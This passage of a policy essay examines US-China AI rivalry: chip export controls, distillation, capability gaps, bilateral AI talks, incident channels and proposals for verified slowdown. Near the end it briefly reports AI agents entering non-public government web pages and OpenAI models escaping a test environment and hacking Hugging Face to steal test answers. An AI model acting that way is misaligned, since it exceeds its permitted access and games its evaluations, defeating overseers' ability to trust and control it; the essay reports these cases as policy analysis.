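In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed.

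The seller must show that exports will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales to China of a chip such as the H200 cannot exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

BIS said the change would help preserve American leadership in AI. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". The decision relaxed one measure for slowing China, but its purpose was still to keep the United States ahead.

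These terms could be useful to a future agreement because licensed sales leave a record of how many chips China has imported and who uses them. Washington has no such record for chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make, so if tighter controls push China towards its own chips, its computing power also becomes harder to count. But the records go only to the American government, and Chinese companies may fear that a list of their customers would help American intelligence. Coe and Vaynman found the same fear behind many failed arms inspections.

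The rule left in place BIS's presumption against licensing H200s for a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia, although the same company could apply for them for one in China. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls under the pretext of national security, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

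### Copied models and the Anthropic order

A developer can also catch up through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Distillation reduces the research and computing power the developer needs, and chip controls cannot prevent it.

In January 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was substantial evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. DeepSeek had earlier said that its training data included web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately trained on such answers.

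If the accusations are right, China's progress depends partly on access to American models, and cutting off that access would slow it. That gives American laboratories a reason to be more secretive. A company that breaks another's terms of use also makes its country's promises seem less trustworthy, even if the government had no part in it.

The strongest restriction on models so far was less obviously connected to China. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) did not mention China. Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but that the method had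 revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and report malicious use, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the order did not follow a clear, rules-based process and put America's edge at risk, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

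The order is poor evidence of racing because it held back a leading American laboratory. It does show that the US government can make a developer withdraw a model within hours, and an agreement to slow down would need that kind of control.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them by renting time in foreign data centres. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

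On 16 November 2026 BIS moved to limit this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts 12 million TPP at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the work among several buildings. Existing operators have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, because BIS considers those countries likely routes for smuggling.

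The Commerce Department said advanced AI could help an adversary develop weapons and carry out cyber-espionage (Barik, *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy*). The next day, China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus reached by the two leaders. It promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

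American domestic politics helps explain the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a woman whom US authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied that she was a spy, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over possible breaches of the chip controls. The same day, three Republican committee chairmen called for adding four export-control bills to the annual defence legislation, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, saw the rule as a hasty product of political pressure and rivalry between departments.

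### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one capability score and measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. It puts the average delay since 2023 at seven months, ranging from four to 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, almost the same as the 144.9 of OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, similarly found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026).

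Other comparisons put China closer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". The performance gap was 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up.

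In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3. In tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites and apps that users see. In Arena's broader ranking of text models, it placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had until then taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead. A strong result in coding does not establish parity in other areas. CAISI called its comparison preliminary and based its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

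Trump says that the United States is leading China and will stay ahead, and BIS called the United States the global leader in AI when it announced the November rule. The measurements also show the United States ahead overall, but the lead is short enough for one model release to shake confidence in it. Chinese experts quoted by the Global Times said the new curbs would not stop China's steady progress, and the record since 2022 is consistent with that.

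### More effort, less capability

The controls probably raised Chinese effort and also held back Chinese capability, but the size of either effect is hard to estimate. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Yet the gap between Chinese and leading US models has stayed at several months while the rules grew stricter.

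That steady distance does not establish whether the controls worked. Without them, China might have caught up, but the difference in private AI investment might also be enough to explain a lag of several months. The Next Web reports that this investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The controls also did not fully block access to restricted chips. According to Business Standard, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

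Richardson's arms-race equations show why the balance between the two effects matters. Controls make each Chinese advance more expensive, which raises the braking term *b*, but they can also raise China's grievance *h* or its reaction *l*. In the earlier example with *k* = *l* = 0.9, both countries settle at 10 units. If controls raise China's *b* and *h* by half, China settles at 3.5 units and the United States at 4.1, so the controls calm the race even though China's grievance grows. But if they raise *b* only to 1.2 and *l* to 1.4, both countries' levels grow without limit. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

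### Contacts and bargaining power

The controls have not cut off contact between the two governments. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the November rule, their third meeting of 2026. But Beijing is willing to break off talks over other disputes, as it did in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms-control talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan.

The chip dispute's damage to trust is harder to see. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety but did not address the chip restrictions. So the two leaders can discuss AI, but apparently without settling the dispute that most affects how fast each side can develop it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough "institutional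 capacity" to settle disputes without the presidents. In November, the two governments left the chip dispute to their spokespeople.

The controls gave Washington something to trade. In 2025 it suspended an expansion of its blacklist and got relief from China's new rare-earth limits, and the two sides have since extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. The bargain restored rare-earth supplies but did not require either country to slow its AI development. Trading the controls also weakens Washington's argument that they protect national security, because Beijing may ask why such a restriction is negotiable. If it is negotiable, Beijing has a reason to acquire more leverage of its own.

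### Is there a race at all?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to build superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to build superintelligence first. They add that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it repeatedly loosened its chip controls, though they wrote this before the November rule.

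Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes that regulation helps China. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies with earlier interest groups that had privileged information about a foreign threat and exaggerated it. They warn that if the story becomes widely accepted, China may feel compelled to race, and the false claim would become true through the security dilemma.

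Chinese policy documents give them some support. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is ambitious but does not require superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and targets more than 90% adoption of AI agents and similar tools by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" and its risks. The Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

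Some Chinese companies are more explicit. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Americans are therefore not the only ones who talk this way, but these are the companies' goals, and Beijing might not give them the money or chips to pursue them.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the US and China are rivals because they have incompatible aims for the world order, and that AI is a means of pursuing those aims. They therefore think the search for an explicit race to AGI misses the point. They argue that Beijing favours international rules because it is behind in models and hardware and would gain if others slowed down while it continued. They also expect Beijing to cheat, because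 the Communist Party, unlike American courts, would not enforce an agreement at home.

Dodge and Hochberg's best evidence is of smuggling and espionage. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Three and a half months before that disclosure, China's premier had proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should tighten its controls and go as fast as possible. They say Claude largely wrote the part of their article that reviews this evidence. The evidence also shows only that China wants the technology and will break American rules to get it, not whether it would break an agreement it had made that limited both sides.

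The two camps can interpret the open release of Chinese models in opposite ways. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, as DeepSeek had done with its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already taken such openness as a sign that there was no race, whereas Dodge and Hochberg see free Chinese models as a way to undercut the American companies that pay for frontier research. Business Standard reports that, since Kimi K3's release, US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models on security grounds. If they impose restrictions, Chinese laboratories will have less reason to publish their models.

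## US-China talks on AI and the international AI summits

The United States and China began to talk about AI while they were restricting each other's supplies. These talks are the best available evidence on whether coordination and slower racing can reinforce each other. If they can, each meeting should produce contacts, definitions or tests that make the next agreement easier, and both governments should eventually feel less need to hurry.

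### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks when they met near San Francisco the previous November. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the Geneva talks as in-depth, professional and constructive.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts to the talks, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Engineers who want to compare tests and diplomats who want to protest about trade restrictions have little to offer each other, and neither group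 leaves with a counterpart it can contact later.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had said much the same in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his country's restraint conditional on the other's. Each government already thought the policy sensible, and they negotiated when and where to announce it. Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by how much it changes behaviour, and by that standard the statement achieved little. But it did put agreed wording on record that later negotiators could extend.

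The second round of the Geneva talks never took place. It was not put on the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Fudan University, and the dialogue stalled for more than a year. One meeting had not built enough capacity for the dialogue to survive a change of president. In the *Intelligence Rising* games, a change of president could also cause agreements to collapse.

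### Mythos and the Beijing summit

An announcement by the American company Anthropic probably did more to restart the talks than any result of the Geneva meeting. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that the company would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for talks between the two governments.

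Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May (South China Morning Post, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists.

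The subject made agreement easier because neither government wants a criminal gang to have a model that can break into banks, and neither has to give up anything to say so. But the protocol would not cover how the two governments themselves might use such models.

According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent also did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and he wanted to build American practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". Fudan University reads this as an ambition to compete over norms. Washington proposed a new warning mechanism in September, even though the Chinese model Kimi K3 had shaken confidence in the American lead in July. This seems to count against Bessent's view that the talks depended on that lead, though American officials still believed they were ahead.

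### The Washington agreements

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of national security incidents involving AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Bessent said more transparency between the two leading AI powers was very important. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said American export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion.

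At the Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for handling incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

The American statement called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is now the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so an American promise about SI covers far more than what researchers call superintelligence. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's foreign ministry continued to call the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (EconoTimes). Two governments that want to warn each other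 about an "SI incident" need to mean the same thing by the term.

### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

China's commerce ministry counts the New York conversation as the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). By that count, the dialogue began during a tariff negotiation, several days before the presidents announced it. On 8 October, a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

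Taiwan's *United Daily News* (2026) reported on 21 November that the next round was due on 27 November and that preparations were again running through the trade mechanism. It is unclear whether that round took place. The two governments have therefore held at least one official conversation on AI since Trump returned to office, but the dialogue may not yet have met as a separate body.

The trade mechanism already has staff and senior officials who know each other from working on tariffs, and this is helping a new agreement on AI get started. But trade negotiators cannot compare methods for testing a model, and the mismatch at Geneva could recur. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both sides pair senior officials with technical experts.

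Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Negotiators were still due to settle the details in Shenzhen the following week. No staff had been announced and no test of the line had been reported, so the channel was still only an agreement, with no sign that it worked.

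A communication line also works only if both sides are willing to answer it. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In both cases Beijing withheld contact during a dispute, when a warning channel would be most useful. The September memorandum on military communication suggests that both governments see the problem.

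### Human involvement in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI. No written statement released after the meeting included this, according to VOA.

The Chinese account overlaps with Bessent's but is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Human control could include control of weapons, but it could equally refer to preventing a civilian system from escaping its operators.

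Bessent first described the promise as covering "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would break the broad version but might be allowed under the narrow one. The word "involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, because an officer who spends two seconds approving each of a machine's recommendations is involved in every strike but may have little control over them.

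TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard. Outsiders can see a battleship being built, but they can't see whether a person in a command post weighed a decision or merely confirmed it. The software that would show this is among the things armies most want to hide.

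Human involvement slows decisions, so both armed forces have reasons to test the limits of the promise to maintain it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, four days after the Washington agreements.

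### What the AI summits left behind

Governments had already begun meeting in larger groups. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the summits that followed.

| Summit | What it left in place | What weakened or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU; British and American institutes for testing AI; a regular scientific report | Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 |
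| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety promises from 16 companies, including China's Zhipu; a plan for a network of institutes | No outside body enforces the promises; China did not sign the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | A declaration with 61 signatories, including China | The United States and Britain refused to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A voluntary declaration that both the United States and China endorsed | No binding duties |

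The institutes are the most substantial item in the table because they employ people who can test models. In November 2024, ten institutes or similar government offices formed an international network to share research and develop common methods. China was not a member. In the network's first joint exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's openly available models and found that small differences in method could change the results. Governments trying to agree on when a model is dangerous would face the same problem, and solving it takes practice.

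The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in December the network also removed "safety" from its name. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay from China Focus, the international relations graduate Yaqi Li takes the new names as a sign of a real change of purpose. Li writes that "safety" implies a risk that countries share, while "security" implies an advantage to maximise.

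The work has continued, and CAISI tested Chinese models in 2026. The US government therefore still has the skills that a joint inspection would need, but it was using them to measure a rival. In February 2025 China set up a counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, a loose coalition that includes bodies with direct government ties. Both countries now have testers, but there is no test that both governments run and whose result both accept.

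None of the summit agreements requires governments to report accidents, submit models for testing or admit inspectors. The Seoul commitments come closest. In them, companies promised to publish the level of danger at which they would stop developing or releasing a model, though they can revise that level later.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and must publish a report each year. The first two dialogues were scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both the panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military AI.

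The AI panel is a standing institution, so it doesn't need a willing host each year. But it advises governments that have set no limits, whereas the Montreal Protocol's panels advised members who could tighten an existing limit.

The United States has turned against this track. In 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, with China among the co-sponsors. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, told the Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, China Focus reports. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. China wants the UN to have the central role, and its foreign ministry repeated this two days after the Washington agreements, according to the state news agency Xinhua.

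China has so far given up little by supporting the UN bodies, because they place no requirements on Chinese developers. Its support also gives it a forum where the United States has no veto. The two governments can therefore keep disputing which forum to use even when they agree on a risk.

### Unofficial talks and joint research

Li argues that official cooperation on AI between the US and China broke down in 2025, but that research cooperation grew. Diplomats call such unofficial contacts Track II. For example, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. Private foundations fund it, and it has held twelve rounds, continuing through a pandemic and a trade war.

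Its most tangible product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two groups published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Negotiators can use it to see where the definitions differ, though it doesn't force the two countries to adopt a single one. Li writes that no mechanism feeds the glossary into the work of the American standards agency, and the official dialogue now has two names.

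Researchers have agreed on more of the substance than governments have. Leading scientists from the US and China have met five times since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including copying itself without human approval and helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed a list of research priorities drawn up after a conference in Singapore.

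According to Li, this work survived because the technical risks are the same in both countries, no mature international body assesses them, and many of the researchers know each other from earlier jobs. Climate cooperation, by contrast, depended on presidents and shrank when one of them lost interest.

There is less evidence that the talks have grown than that they have survived. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the scientists' meetings both began before 2025, and Li lists events without comparing their number or size from year to year. The UN panel and the scientific report that began at Bletchley Park have also started to provide the international assessment that was missing. Li thought an official framework might not follow under the Trump administration, but one did within months.

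It is also hard to show that the unofficial work led to the official agreements. On 11 May 2026, two days before Trump reached Beijing, American and Chinese experts met at a conference held by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy. In *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization*, Thornton and Sparkman (2026) report that both sides thought talk of an "AI race" was counterproductive and could encourage reckless behaviour. They recommend high-level channels for AI incidents, and the governments agreed on one in September. The unofficial talks may have prepared the way for that agreement, but officials could have thought of a hotline on their own, since the Cold War hotline is famous.

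American participants have trouble reaching their government. They mostly depend on private donors, and Li says they work apart from the security specialists who advise Congress. Chinese participants are closer to the state, which gives them more influence at home but makes their American colleagues wonder whose views they are expressing.

### Did incidents with AI agents prompt the channel?

In 2026, several AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, did things their developers had not intended. In June, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise, and the government did not learn of this until September. In October, security researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent said some agents had browsed in unintended ways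 while it was evaluating other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Mythos is a better explanation for why the talks restarted than these incidents, which came after Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May. The incidents may have shaped the agreement, though. In May Bessent spoke about keeping models from criminals, and by November he was speaking about prompt warnings when a country's own models cause a serious incident. But AFP presents the incidents as background to the talks, and neither Bessent nor China cited them in their statements as the reason for the channel. The governments may also have wanted something to announce at a friendly summit.

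The Medicare case might not have triggered a warning between Washington and Beijing, since the developer was American and the website Australian. It still shows the delay that a warning channel would have to overcome, because a government cannot pass on a warning that its own companies have not given it.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China lack both shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and a common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

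Suppose AI agents running in China break into an American power company, and Washington thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Washington expects Beijing to send a warning that it was an accident after 80% of accidents, and to send the same warning falsely after 20% of attacks. If a warning arrives, the probability of an accident rises from 50% to 80%. If Beijing would also send the warning after 80% of attacks, it carries no information and the probability stays at 50%.

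The absence of a warning also changes the estimate, raising the probability of an attack to 80% under the original figures. This holds only if Beijing reports most accidents. If Chinese laboratories hide their mistakes and only 30% of accidents lead to a warning, the true probability of an attack when no warning arrives is about 53%. Washington, still expecting a warning after 80% of accidents, will believe the probability is 80%. A channel that is wrongly thought reliable can therefore be more dangerous than no channel.

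Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal things that might hurt their reputation, and China has few independent testers who could find the problems instead. If two governments set up a channel for sharing warnings, neither can take a lack of warnings as a sign of safety unless both countries require their laboratories to report problems.

### The case for small steps

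MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue should be a series of regular meetings between experts from both governments, not a negotiation. The experts would compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and faulty code in critical infrastructure. Each government would then act on what it learned without waiting for the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, calls these "parallel" actions. Limits could come later, once the meetings had restored some trust.

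The advantage of sharing safety tests is that neither side has a commitment to break. A government that learns a better test from its rival benefits even if the rival breaks off the talks the next day. Nuclear history offers some support for this. Test-ban negotiations created a need to detect underground explosions, and seismologists got better at it even though the negotiations kept failing.

Others want more ambitious talks from the start. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would seek limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for agreed red lines in areas such as cyber operations and military escalation. Either proposal would require more of the two governments and so reveal more about them. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both too ambitious for the next phase.

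They also disagree with Fudan University about chips. They would keep export controls out of the talks so that the worst dispute cannot block progress on the others, whereas Fudan calls chips the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity. Events in November support keeping export controls separate for now, because the new chip rule did not stop the Shenzhen summit. But this also takes the measures Beijing resents most off the agenda, and Beijing may find an American safety proposal hard to trust while those controls remain in force.

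### The case that talk leaves racing untouched

The US and Chinese governments both welcome coordination on AI that does not slow their developers. In November Trump told CBS News, "I don't mind guardrails," but said he did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position", according to AFP. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. China's foreign ministry has dismissed American calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times.

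Trump's reasons for refusing to slow down are mixed. If he fears that China would overtake the United States, a reliable way to check on China might change his mind. But Frudd reports that he has also said he would accept reasonable rules only if they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". A president who wants the money would keep going even if he trusted Beijing completely. China's position is also unclear, since "fear-mongering" could express real doubt about the danger or a suspicion that slowing down would preserve the American lead.

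Public statements cannot show whether the US and Chinese governments are in a coordination trap, because a government that prefers racing and one that races only because it fears its rival would say much the same things.

Even if it works perfectly, the incident channel does little to reduce a state's fear that its rival is secretly racing ahead. In the stag hunt described earlier, an early-warning system made restraint safer because it revealed a breakout. The incident channel carries only what the sender chooses to report, and a state that was cheating would not report it. The channel is still useful because it can reduce the risk that an accident leads to a clash, but a state that fears cheating needs verification.

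Talks can correct mistaken beliefs, such as Trump's claim this month that China "has no guardrails". AFP notes that Beijing has complex rules on the use of AI and that some Chinese companies deliberately limit their models' hacking abilities. An American president who underestimates Chinese caution will also underestimate the chance of Chinese restraint. Chinese experts could raise his estimate, without giving up much, by showing their American counterparts how those rules work.

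### How far the upward turn has gone

Coordination has clearly increased since the standstill of 2025. It has built some capacity, mostly by borrowing from the trade talks, but the official dialogue has not yet used the national institutes and unofficial networks that have the strongest technical skills. Racing has not decreased, and Bessent still says the United States must stay ahead.

It is too early to expect much effect from agreements only a few months old. US-China relations had also warmed generally by 2026, which could explain the talks without any feedback between coordination and racing. AI was only one of many subjects at the year's three summits. The new chip rule tested the talks only mildly, since neither president wanted a quarrel.

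The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump's party had just lost both houses of Congress, and one analyst told CNA that this left him less room to keep his promises. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Because the AI talks run through the trade mechanism, a tariff dispute could interrupt them before the channel has its own staff.

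## Proposals for a verified slowdown of AI development

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing does not let either government check whether the other is restraining its AI development. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give them ways to do so. Most are based on the assumption that the two governments will continue to distrust each other, and describe records, inspectors and hardware meant to let them slow down anyway.

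### Tools before a pause

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories include Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

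Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, and did not want a pause. A researcher who would stop tomorrow and one who thinks a slowdown may never be necessary can both sign such a request. A pause in July would also have depended on promises, because outsiders had no reliable way to confirm that a rival laboratory had stopped. The signatories acknowledged that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

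Anthropic raised the idea of a conditional pause in June, around the time of its essay *When AI builds itself*, which discusses the risk of losing control of systems that design their own successors. According to Fudan University, the proposal would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together, subject to effective verification.

The companies gave up little by signing the July statement, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would hold back once the tools existed. But working tools could constrain even companies that signed only for appearances.

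### Amodei's plan and the six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check its training process as well as its finished models. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would help, because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei called a global pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model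 development*.

Anthropic made its commitment to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI soon promised the same. So one company's restraint can prompt another's, at least when the step requires little of them and both answer to the same public.

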